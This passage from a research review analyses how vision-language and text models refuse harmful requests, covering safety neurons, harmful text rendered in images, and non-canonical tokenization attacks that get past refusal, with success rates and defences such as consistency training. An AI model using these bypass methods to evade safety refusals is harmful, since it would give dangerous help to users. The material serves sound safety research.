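Until someone runs that matched comparison, the broadest causal evidence comes from existing models that differ in many ways at once. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Jiaxuan Li, Jiahao Zhang and colleagues at SB Intuitions, a company in Tokyo, searched ten such models for individual neurons that cause refusal, once with harmful text and once with harmful pictures. They found dozens of neurons per model for text and almost none for pictures. Yet switching off the text neurons also made nine of the ten models refuse fewer harmful pictures, so in those nine, refusals of text and pictures depend on at least some of the same neurons.

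Two of the paper's broader conclusions are weaker. Its random controls undercut the claim that visual safety occupies at least 50 directions in the internal state. All four models labeled natively multimodal have separate image encoders, which weakens the claim that the pattern holds in such models.

### Finding neurons that cause refusal

A neuron here is one number that a layer computes while updating the internal state, read at the last token of the input. Each model has about a million candidates, so Li and colleagues began with a cheap filter. They collected harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. For each layer and component, they trained a probe to tell the two groups apart and scored every neuron by

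d = (mean value on refused harmful requests − mean value on answered harmless requests) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation. The score combined the size of d with the sign of the neuron's weight in the probe. Neurons more than three standard deviations from their layer's average passed, which left 1,800 to 2,300 per model, and the 500 highest-ranked went on to a causal test.

That test was mean-activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a harmful request but replaced one neuron's value with its average on harmless requests. If this made refusal less likely, the neuron had been contributing to it. They measured refusal as the total probability of the first tokens of 17 stock refusal phrases, and averaged the drop in that probability over 250 harmful requests.

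Patching almost any neuron changes this score a little, so the researchers also patched 300 control neurons and computed

Z = (candidate's average drop − controls' average drop) / standard deviation of the controls' drops

With 500 candidates, a 5% significance threshold would admit about 25 neurons by chance. To limit these false positives, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which p_i ≤ 0.05 · i/m, and accepts every neuron up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted neurons should then be false discoveries.

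When one neuron in a network is silenced, another often takes over its function. To find these backups, the researchers silenced the confirmed neurons and repeated the search, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL, they confirmed 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in successive rounds. In Gemma 4 31B, they confirmed 64, 29 and 30, so three rounds were not enough to find them all.

### Twenty-four versions of each request

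For the visual search, the researchers built ViSafe-Detect, a set of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. They gave every image the same neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, so that any harm came from the picture alone.

A second set, ViSafe-Eval, tests the resulting neurons on different images. It combines 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions: no image, a blank, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request itself rendered as print, handwriting or a poster. Each condition is used with three text prompts (a directly harmful request, an unrelated harmless question and the neutral instruction), which makes 24 versions of every intent and about 11,300 tests per model. GPT-4o labelled each answer as refusal or compliance. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, and "rendered text" means the plain printed version.

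| Model | Harmful request, no picture | Unrelated question, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
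| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

The rates for written requests are high partly because the researchers kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. The low rates with unrelated questions don't necessarily show a failure, because a model that answers a harmless question next to a harmful picture has usually done nothing wrong. Li and colleagues count refusals in this condition as over-refusal. Qwen2.5-VL refused almost as often with a harmless photograph (18.4%) as with a harmful picture, and Gemma refused slightly more often with the harmless one (19.2%).

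The neutral instruction is more informative because following it with a harmful picture means giving harmful help. Four models refused about 90% of the time, which fits poorly with the researchers' statement that refusal depends mainly on the text rather than the image. GLM-4.1V refused only 10.4%. The published results give no refusal rate for harmless pictures with the same instruction, so it is hard to tell how much of each rate is a response to harm.

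The labels add some uncertainty because the judge's prompt contains the query and the answer but has no field for the picture. It also counts a generic non-answer as a refusal. If a model misreads a violent scene and lists harmless steps, the judge might or might not label the answer a refusal.

The two Qwen3.5 entries probably share one set of weights. Qwen's model card describes a single 9-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning unless this is turned off. If so, changing the reasoning setting alone lowered refusal of harmful pictures from 93.4% to 50.8% and barely affected refusal of written requests.

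Adding an image to a directly harmful request had no consistent effect on refusal rates. Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful image, while Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% to 95.6% with a blank one.

### Harmful text inside a picture

Under the neutral instruction, all ten models refused text rendered as an image more often than harmful pictures. Refusal rates were 61.7% to 100% for rendered text and 10.4% to 93.4% for pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model reading the words in the image, which then trigger refusal learned on text. This is plausible because training can include reading rendered text. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2025) describes training on 220 million images for text recognition, some made by rendering passages from language-model training data.

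But rendered text can also convey a request more precisely than a picture of a scene can, so some of the gap could come from the clarity of the information rather than its format. A fairer comparison would pair each picture with a rendered description of what it shows, without the request.

Other studies find this route unreliable. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three reasoning models a written safety reminder and 100 harmful requests, first as text and then inside images. Harmful compliance rose from 0.0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

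*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found no such increase when it tested 1,000 adversarial prompts as text and as images. Compliance barely differed in Qwen3-VL-4B (48.9% for text, at most 48.2% for images), as expected if text and images share a route. With images, compliance fell from 35.6% to 7.7% in GPT-4o and from 46.6% to 21.6% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, more than half of GPT-4o's drop came from prompts containing machine-optimised strings, on which compliance fell from 76.4% to 4.9%. Rendering those strings as images may have stopped them from working, in which case this part of the drop isn't evidence of stronger refusal.

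The model must also be able to read the text. In the same study, compliance at the smallest font size was 0.3% in GPT-4o and 23.9% in Qwen3-VL. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PALO, an open multilingual model, gave almost no unsafe answers when harmful text appeared in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu script. PALO also gave almost no refusals, so it had probably missed the request. Low compliance with rendered text can therefore mean either that the model refused the request or that it couldn't read it.

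Models don't process rendered text exactly as they do typed text, even when it is legible. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which measures ordinary question answering, found an accuracy gap between the two of 3.1 points for a strong model, rising to 9.2 points for brush-style handwriting.

### Switching the neurons off

The search confirmed between 48 and 130 text neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total or less. In the models for which the paper plots results by layer, most of these neurons were in the middle layers, in the part of the feed-forward step that controls how strongly each signal passes through. The same search with pictures confirmed between 0 and 9 neurons per model, although it covered one more type of component.

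To test what each set does, the researchers fixed all its neurons at their average values for harmless requests. The table shows refusal rates before and after. "Written request" is the average rate over all eight image conditions, and "harmful picture" is the rate for a harmful picture with the neutral instruction.

| Model | Text / visual neurons | Written request, text set off | Harmful picture, text set off | Harmful picture, visual set off |
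|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8 → 12.8 | 62.1 → 37.6 | 62.1 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0 → 6.0 | 56.3 → 30.0 | 56.3 → 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3 → 87.2 | 89.2 → 74.7 | 89.2 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0 → 70.0 | 88.7 → 63.1 | 88.7 → 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3 → 90.3 | 93.4 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 94.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9 → 57.9 | 50.8 → 41.6 | 50.8 → 56.1 |
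| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 88.3 → 45.2 | 57.8 → 44.2 | 57.8 → 55.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 89.3 → 40.4 | 55.4 → 31.1 | 55.4 → 48.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 98.4 → 71.7 | 89.1 → 62.7 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 72.5 → 7.5 | 10.4 → 10.6 | – |

Switching off the text set of neurons cut refusal of written requests by 43 points on average, while switching off the visual set changed it by only about 1. For harmful pictures, switching off the text set cut refusal by 20 points. Switching off the visual set raised it by 5 points on average, with changes in both directions.

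General damage to the models cannot explain the text results, because scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, moved by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) used a different method and also found that masking a small set of selected neurons hurt safety far more than masking random ones.

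The contrast between the text and visual sets is less meaningful because the text set is much larger, with 105 neurons against 1 in Qwen2.5-VL and 73 against 1 in Qwen3-VL-32B. Switching off more neurons would usually have a larger effect. A fairer control would have been to switch off only as many top-ranked text neurons as there were visual neurons.

The few visual neurons seem specific to the images used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL, the single confirmed neuron accounted for 40 points of refusal on held-out images from ViSafe-Detect and none on ViSafe-Eval. One collection supplied 82.5% of ViSafe-Detect's harmful images, so the neuron may respond to a feature common in that collection.

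Some of the text neurons affect how a model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. Li and colleagues divided the drop in judge-scored refusals by the drop in stock refusal phrases. On the 472 written requests, this ratio was 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly stopped using the stock phrases but still declined, and 0.97 in Gemma, where the two drops were almost equal. But on another set of harmful requests, Gemma's ratio was also 0.09, so the ratio depends on the requests as well as the model.

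### Does visual refusal need fifty directions?

The researchers then used generalised eigenvalue decomposition to rank directions in the internal state by how well they separate harmful from harmless inputs, and ablated the top k together.

The effect on refusal stopped growing at about five directions for text but kept growing up to 50 for pictures, and the paper concludes that visual safety occupies at least 50 directions.

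However, removing random directions also lowers refusal of pictures, and the effect grows with k. This table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate in percentage points, as measured by stock phrases.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Picture | Picture, random | Picture minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
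| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

With the random effect subtracted, one direction gives a drop of 25 points and fifty give a drop of 28. Li and colleagues start their own adjusted comparison at five directions, so the drop appears to grow from 22 points to 28, but it grows only from 25 to 28 when the comparison starts at one. Subtraction is a rough correction because the two effects may not be additive, but these figures fit one strong direction at least as well as fifty weak ones.

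The other models have no control with random directions. As the number of directions rose from five to fifty, the effect on pictures grew by 35 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, 15 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 9 in Qwen3-VL-32B. The effect of random directions in Qwen2.5-VL grew by 14 points over the same range. Only the 2-billion-parameter model's growth is clearly too large to be explained by a similar random effect.

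In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the text directions lowered refusal by at most 5 points more than removing random ones, although switching off 105 neurons lowered it by 72 points. So the method missed most of what controls text refusal in that model, and the levelling-off at five directions is not evidence that text refusal occupies five dimensions. The method worked much better in GLM-4.1V, where removing five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points.

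Wang and colleagues found that one direction is enough to control safety refusal in text models. Their standard for counting dimensions is stricter. Adding directions must strengthen control up to some number and then stop helping, both for inducing refusal and for suppressing it. All three extraction methods produced directions that worked, and some clearly different directions gave similar control. The picture experiment tested only suppression, and its raw effect rose and fell as k increased.

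Many directions can separate harmful from harmless inputs even if few of them control refusal. Joad and colleagues found something similar in text models, where all categories of refusal shared a core of features and each category also had its own. Pictures of weapons and self-harm could likewise differ along many directions and still trigger refusal through the same few.

### What "natively multimodal" means in these models

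The paper classes six models as adapted and four as natively multimodal. It finds the same asymmetry in both groups and argues that the way images enter the model is therefore unlikely to be the cause. It cites Shukor and colleagues for the native label, but none of the four models meets their definition, which requires training from scratch on all types of input at once, without a pretrained language model or image encoder.

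Google DeepMind gave Gemma 4 31B a separate image encoder with 550 million parameters. The encoder-free Gemma 4 12B is not among the ten models. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is further from the definition because it is an adapter-based model. According to its technical report, the developers used a small connector to join an existing image encoder, AIMv2-Huge, to an existing text model, GLM-4-9B-0414.

The remaining two entries are Qwen3.5-9B with and without written reasoning. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement (February 2026) calls the family natively multimodal through "early text-vision fusion", but Qwen's model card lists a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder". According to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), Qwen3.5 and the older Qwen3-VL both convert images with an encoder. Qwen3.5 feeds the image features into the backbone only once, at the start, while Qwen3-VL feeds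 them in again at several depths. "Early fusion" here seems to describe how Alibaba trained the model, and the network still processes images separately before combining them with text.

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 can still count as native in the looser sense that their pretraining included images from the start. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* classifies models more precisely, by whether their image-only layers come before the backbone, sit inside it or do not exist, and by whether developers pretrained those layers. All ten models have image-only layers before the backbone, so the neuron study provides no evidence about early-fusion models. Running the same search on Gemma 4 12B would be an obvious next step.

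The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. InternVL3.5-8B has a Qwen3 text backbone, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), and the 14B version probably does too. That would leave Gemma and GLM, the two models in which the search found no visual neurons, as the only ones without a Qwen language model.

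### Shared machinery and missed neurons

There is causal evidence that some of the neurons involved in refusing written requests also contribute to refusing pictures, and it is clearest in Gemma. Neurons identified using only text accounted for 26.4 points of Gemma's refusal of harmful pictures and 26.7 points of its refusal of written requests. The figures for Qwen3-VL-32B were similar, at 25.6 and 27.0 points. In Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, the text neurons mattered more for pictures (32.7 points) than for written requests (8.0).

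The text neurons do not seem to produce all refusals of pictures. With these neurons switched off, Qwen3-VL-2B refused only 6.0% of written requests but still refused 30.0% of harmful pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 12.8% and 37.6%. These models may have another way of refusing pictures, or the judge may have counted some harmless or confused answers as refusals. Reading the remaining cases would show which. Gemma's picture refusals after the switch-off are much less informative, because most of its text refusals remained too. *Compositional Unalignment* describes safety neurons as "shared unevenly across modalities", which fits the data better than saying that text safety is concentrated and visual safety is diffuse.

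The Gemma results also show a limit of the search. The visual search confirmed none of Gemma's neurons, although the 123 neurons confirmed on text together had a large effect on pictures. Small individual effects alone don't explain this well, because the same neurons had about the same combined effect on written requests, where the search confirmed them individually. The visual search may never have tested them, because neurons that detect blood or weapons could have filled its 500-neuron shortlist. That shortlist came from comparing refused harmful pictures with answered harmless ones, which differ in subject and source as well as in the model's response. Comparing refused harmful pictures with answered harmful ones would reduce this problem, and patching the 123 text neurons individually on pictures would test the explanation directly.

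The test can also miss backup neurons. If two neurons can each sustain refusal alone, patching either one changes nothing, so neither passes. Later rounds are meant to catch such pairs by silencing the neurons confirmed earlier, but when the first round confirms none, the second searches an unchanged model. This happened in Qwen3-VL-32B, where the first visual round confirmed no neurons and the second confirmed one. That neuron probably passed because of a new draw of control neurons or some other variation between runs.

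The patching score covers only the first token of an answer, so it would miss a refusal that begins by describing the picture. It also suits the two reasoning models poorly, because their first token normally begins their written reasoning.

A weak visual signal would also be hard to find one neuron at a time. *V-DEAL* (2026) measured how strongly harmful videos align with a refusal direction and found that, when the accompanying question was harmless, the alignment was usually weaker than for openly harmful text. If harmful images behave the same way, they may activate the refusal mechanism they share with text too weakly to trigger a refusal, so the failure need not involve a separate visual mechanism.

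All these interventions took place inside the backbone, which is a reasonable place to look. In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) found that removing a single refusal direction affected refusal when they did it in the backbone, but not in image encoders or connectors. But an encoder could discard the details that make a picture recognisably harmful, and a search of the backbone's neurons would not find them.

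## The same text split into different tokens

A harmful picture and a written request differ in both content and format, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a missed refusal. With text, researchers can keep every character the same, split the sentence into different tokens, and check whether the model still refuses. Some models that refuse a request every time when it is split in the usual way give harmful help when it is split in an unusual way. Adding a refusal direction to the model's internal state restores most of the refusals, so the refusal mechanism is still there but the unusual tokens don't trigger it.

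### How one string gets many splits

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the token list, the software starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a set size. To split new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. A given string therefore always produces the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

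Other token sequences can spell the same string. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin" (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). The number of possible splits grows quickly with the length of the text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization of "revolution" is the single whole-word token. The word can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", and each of the three longer pieces can stay whole or break into letters, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 more splits, or 9 in total. A phrase of ten such words would have at least 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

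Real token lists allow even more splits. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), Geh, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2's list and counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the paper's abstract. A model is normally trained on only one split of each text, the one its tokenizer produces.

### Meaning mostly survives

Models still understand most of these unfamiliar sequences. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-trained models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the questions into tokens at random. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When every word was split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

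The early layers seem to put split words back together. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this as a core process in language models, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced it to layer 1 in Llama 2 7B. There, attention carries information forward from a word's earlier pieces, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence, since blocking attention between a word's letters in early layers made the model worse both at recovering the word and at its task.

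The recovery is incomplete. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) measured how far splitting a prompt into different tokens moves the model's internal state at the last token. Over OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, the average shift shrank in the early and middle layers they examined but grew in the final layer. Only a normalisation step separates that final measurement from the layer before it, so the growth may partly reflect a change of scale.

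A model can also understand an odd split without responding to it normally. Zheng and colleagues found that base models treat such text as misspelled and imitate the mistakes, producing phrases like "I aam glade". Supervised fine-tuning mostly fixes this, so ordinary helpfulness extends to token sequences that were not in the fine-tuning data, but refusal extends to them less reliably.

### Refusal can fail when only the split changes

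Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck were the first to measure this failure, in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more relevant help with the harmful request. On AdvBench, all three models scored about 0.02 with canonical tokenization. Splits chosen to weaken refusal raised the scores to 0.15 for Gemma 2, 0.21 for OLMo 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3. The same splits also raised the share of requests missed by Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests for harm, from 3.27% to 16.15%.

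Geh and colleagues attribute the safety failure to safety training using far less text than pretraining. In their account, pretraining uses enough text for knowledge of a string to spread to its other splits, but safety training leaves refusal tied to the canonical split. They suggest that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining. According to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), earlier work had demonstrated the failure only in English.

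The practical danger is limited because an attacker has to submit token numbers instead of text. A service that accepts only text does its own splitting, and one that accepts token numbers can convert them to text and split it again. Geh and colleagues caution that this conversion can lose information because several token numbers may stand for the same string. Neither measure protects a model whose weights are public, but fine-tuning can remove refusal from such a model anyway. The failure is more interesting as evidence that refusal can depend on how a request is split into tokens, even when its text is unchanged.

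### Uneven effects of a single split

The most detailed study is *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, November 2026). It begins with ordinary prediction in the base version of OLMo-2-7B, using harmless sentences. The researchers replaced one canonical token with two shorter ones and measured the effect on a fixed continuation y:

Δ = log P(y | t) − log P(y | t′)

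where t is the canonical sequence and t′ the altered one. A positive Δ means that the split made the continuation less likely. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

Across 526 possible splits in twenty sentences, the median split made the continuation about 10% less likely (+0.11 nats), while 39.2% of splits made it more likely. The largest change came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", which made the continuation about 56 times less likely (+4.02 nats).

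Wolf and colleagues also split sixteen of the sentences up to 20 times in a row. Of the variation in the results, 36% came from a rise common to all the sentences, 43% was specific to the sentence, and only 21% depended on which splits they made. Some texts are therefore much more sensitive to splitting than others. These measurements concern prediction, though. In an earlier version of the experiments, sensitivity to single splits only weakly predicted which harmful requests would get past refusal.

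### A refusal signal that goes missing

The safety tests used the instruction-trained OLMo-2-7B and 200 AdvBench requests. With canonical tokenization, no request produced an unsafe answer. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens produced unsafe answers on 22.8% of attempts, and splits chosen to weaken refusal produced them for 40.0% of requests. The automatic judge probably overstates these rates, since a hand check of 56 answers it had labelled unsafe found that only 39 gave harmful help. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. A second judge gave lower rates throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

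Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on the model's internal state at the last prompt token, using only canonical tokenization. The "refusal probe" separates harmful from harmless requests at this token, where the state mainly reflects refusal, according to Zhao and colleagues. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. The table shows each probe's accuracy on 63 harmful requests not used to train it.

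| Split of the request | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the chosen split | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to weaken refusal | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splitting damages both refusal and topic information. Choosing the split to weaken refusal lowers the refusal probe's score by another 28.6 points but changes the topic probe's score by only one request. This makes sense because the model can give relevant harmful help only if it still encodes what the request is about.

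Changing the splits can also hide a request's topic while leaving its harmfulness detectable. When the researchers chose splits to hide the topic, they succeeded for 73.5% of the requests whose topic the topic probe had identified correctly, but the refusal probe still flagged 90.5% of all 63 requests as harmful. They ran this test before correcting an error in their attack software and have not repeated it.

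The probes don't show whether the information disappears or only changes form. Wolf and colleagues argue that it disappears, because retraining the probe on each model's own states recovered nothing in the original model. But they again used canonical tokenization for the retraining, so the original model's probe was effectively the same as before. Training a probe on unusual splits would be a better test.

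Steering provides causal evidence that the later layers can still turn the right internal signal into a refusal, as with images in adapter-based models. The researchers computed a refusal direction at layer 16 from canonical requests and added it while the model answered the 80 requests that had produced unsafe answers. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and the unsafe rate fell to 5.0%. A random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left the unsafe rate at 92.5%. The intervention is too indiscriminate to use as a defence, however, because in an earlier run it also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless requests.

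### Splitting the prompt or the answer

An obvious remedy is to include unusual splits in training. Steger and colleagues found that this helped on multiple-choice questions about spelling. When they chose splits to cause mistakes, a small Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 6.1%, while one fine-tuned on random splits had 69.6%. They did not measure refusal. Wolf and colleagues proved two propositions that explain why varying the split of the prompt during training has a different effect from varying the split of the text the model has to predict.

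Let x be a text, t one of its valid splits, and q the probabilities with which the tokenizer chooses among them. The model's probability for the text, P(x), is the sum of its probabilities for all the splits. If training varies the split of the predicted text, the average loss is

E[−log P(t)] = E[−log P(x)] + E[H(q)] + E[KL(q ‖ P)]

Here H(q) is the entropy of the tokenizer's choice, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. The last term measures the mismatch between the tokenizer's probabilities for the splits and the model's, and is never negative. Even a perfect model therefore has an extra loss of H(q), because it cannot predict with certainty how the tokenizer will split each word. If the nine splits of "revolution" in the toy list are equally likely, the extra loss is log 9, or about 2.2 nats. An ordinary tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, so its entropy is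 zero.

The best possible model in this setting also learns to write non-canonical tokens, and experiments show the same tendency. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B with randomly split prompts and answers. Heavy splitting lowered attack success to 4.5%, but 42% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical. At a more moderate setting, 92% of them were non-canonical.

The other proposition covers training that varies only the prompt. Let Z be the prompt's text, z a random split of it, and X the answer, which keeps its canonical tokenization. The average loss is then

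E[−log P(X | z)] = H(X | Z) + D + C

where P(X | z) is the model's probability for the canonical tokens of the answer. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for anyone who knows the prompt. D measures how far the model's predicted answers are from the true distribution, and C is the cost of giving any probability to non-canonical versions of the answer. Both D and C can be zero, so the minimum is H(X | Z), exactly as in ordinary training. The reason is that the random split depends only on the prompt's text and so contains no extra information about the answer.

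This makes it safe in principle to vary the prompt, since the ideal model for the new task is also ideal for the old one. But the proof applies to an ideal model, and fine-tuning a real one on a few thousand prompts can still damage its other abilities.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to harmful requests wrapped in misleading text. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to match its own outputs reduced attack success on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Training it to match its internal states rather than its outputs caused fewer needless refusals but stopped fewer attacks.

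Wolf and colleagues adapted the idea to different splits of the same prompt. A frozen copy of the model receives the canonical version t, and the copy being trained receives a random split t′. One form of the training matches outputs by minimising

Σ_j KL(P_frozen(· | t, y_<j) ‖ P_trained(· | t′, y_<j))

where y is an answer that the frozen copy has written and y_<j is the part before token j. The other form matches the internal state h at the last prompt token by minimising

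‖h_trained(t′) − h_frozen(t)‖² / ‖h_frozen(t)‖²

averaged over layers. Neither requires people to write refusals. The main training set contained 320 harmful requests and about 3,800 ordinary instructions, and random splitting made the prompts 3.6 times as long on average.

The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B. The researchers chose new splits to attack each trained model.

| Training | Attack success | Refusal probe under attack | Over-refusal |
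|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 31.7% | 6.5% |
| Match outputs, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 33.3% | 4.5% |
| Match outputs, mixed prompts | 2.0% | 92.1% | 6.8% |
| Match states, mixed prompts | 3.8% | 98.4% | 6.4% |

Training on mixed prompts took only 700 steps, which suggests that this failure can be fixed without building safety into pretraining. However, the splits had to be fairly extreme. Attack success was still 16.5% when training prompts were only 1.28 times as long as usual.

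The benefit extended to spelling errors, which can be entered as ordinary text without access to token numbers. Random character errors raised the original model's rate of unsafe answers from 0 to 19.5%, while the two models trained on mixed prompts stayed at or below 1.0%. The model trained only on harmless prompts did worse than the original, at 26.5%.

### The price of consistency

The side effects were modest in OLMo-2-7B but severe in some smaller models. The next table adds results for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and for a different attack that appends machine-chosen text to the request. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Changes are in percentage points. The OLMo attack figures come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

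| Model and what was matched | Attack by splitting | Attack by added text | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, outputs | 32.0% → 0.5% | 41.0% → 22.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, states | 32.0% → 1.5% | 41.0% → 17.0% | −29.3 | −2.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, outputs | 40.0% → 2.8% | 65.5% → 81.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, states | 40.0% → 3.2% | 65.5% → 45.5% | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, outputs | 38.5% → 9.5% | 46.5% → 73.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 |
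| Gemma-3-4B, states | 38.5% → 4.0% | 46.5% → 24.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 |

Training to match outputs made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to added text. Training to match states helped against both attacks in all three models, but it nearly destroyed Llama's performance on general knowledge and Gemma's on mathematics. The Gemma model trained this way also produced degenerate text, such as a single repeated word, in 29% of its answers on the over-refusal test. Matching states along the answer as well as at the end of the prompt preserved much more ability in the smaller models but left Gemma more vulnerable to added text. In Llama, every form of training increased over-refusal.

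More splits are also a poor substitute for more prompts. Keeping only one-eighth of the prompts in Llama's output-matching training raised attack success from 2.2% to 6.0%. Using eight times as many splits for each remaining prompt raised it further, to 20.6%. Extra splits add no new information about what people might ask, as the proposition about prompts implies. Matching states along the answer kept attack success near 1% to 3% however few prompts remained.

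### Closer states without the refusals

The model trained only on harmless prompts is the most revealing case for the shared-representation assumption. Its training reduced attack success only from 40.0% to 31.5%, yet it moved the internal states of harmful requests much closer to those of their canonical versions. The average squared distance at the final layer fell from 0.583 to 0.133 for splits chosen against the original model, but the refusal probe barely improved.

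If two splits of the same prompt produced identical final states at the end of the prompt, the model would give the same probabilities for the first word of its reply. But an average distance between states can hide a difference in the small part that affects refusal. Suppose an unusual split moves a state by 3 units in directions unrelated to refusal and by 1.5 units away from refusal. The squared distance is 9 + 2.25 = 11.25. Training that removes only the unrelated shift eliminates 80% of the squared distance but leaves the refusal score as low as before.

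The three-quarters figure also overstates the recovery. At layer 16, where adding the refusal direction restored refusals, the distance fell only by about half, from 0.690 to 0.339. The distances and attack rates also come from different splits, because the researchers chose new splits when they attacked the trained model. They did not report how far the new splits moved its states. When the training mix included harmful requests, the final-layer distance fell to 0.013 and refusal did return, so a small enough distance may still be sufficient to restore refusal.

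Even within text, refusal depends on the form of the input as well as its meaning. The claim that inputs with the same meaning reach the same state does not hold for two tokenizations of one sentence, although the steering results suggest that the model can still use the same refusal mechanism for both. A byte-level model avoids this problem because each string has only one byte sequence, but random spelling errors change bytes as well as tokens. For models that keep a tokenizer, measuring how far each successful attack moves the state along the refusal direction, before and after training, would be more informative than measuring overall distance.

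## Byte-level models and the transfer of post-training by weight addition

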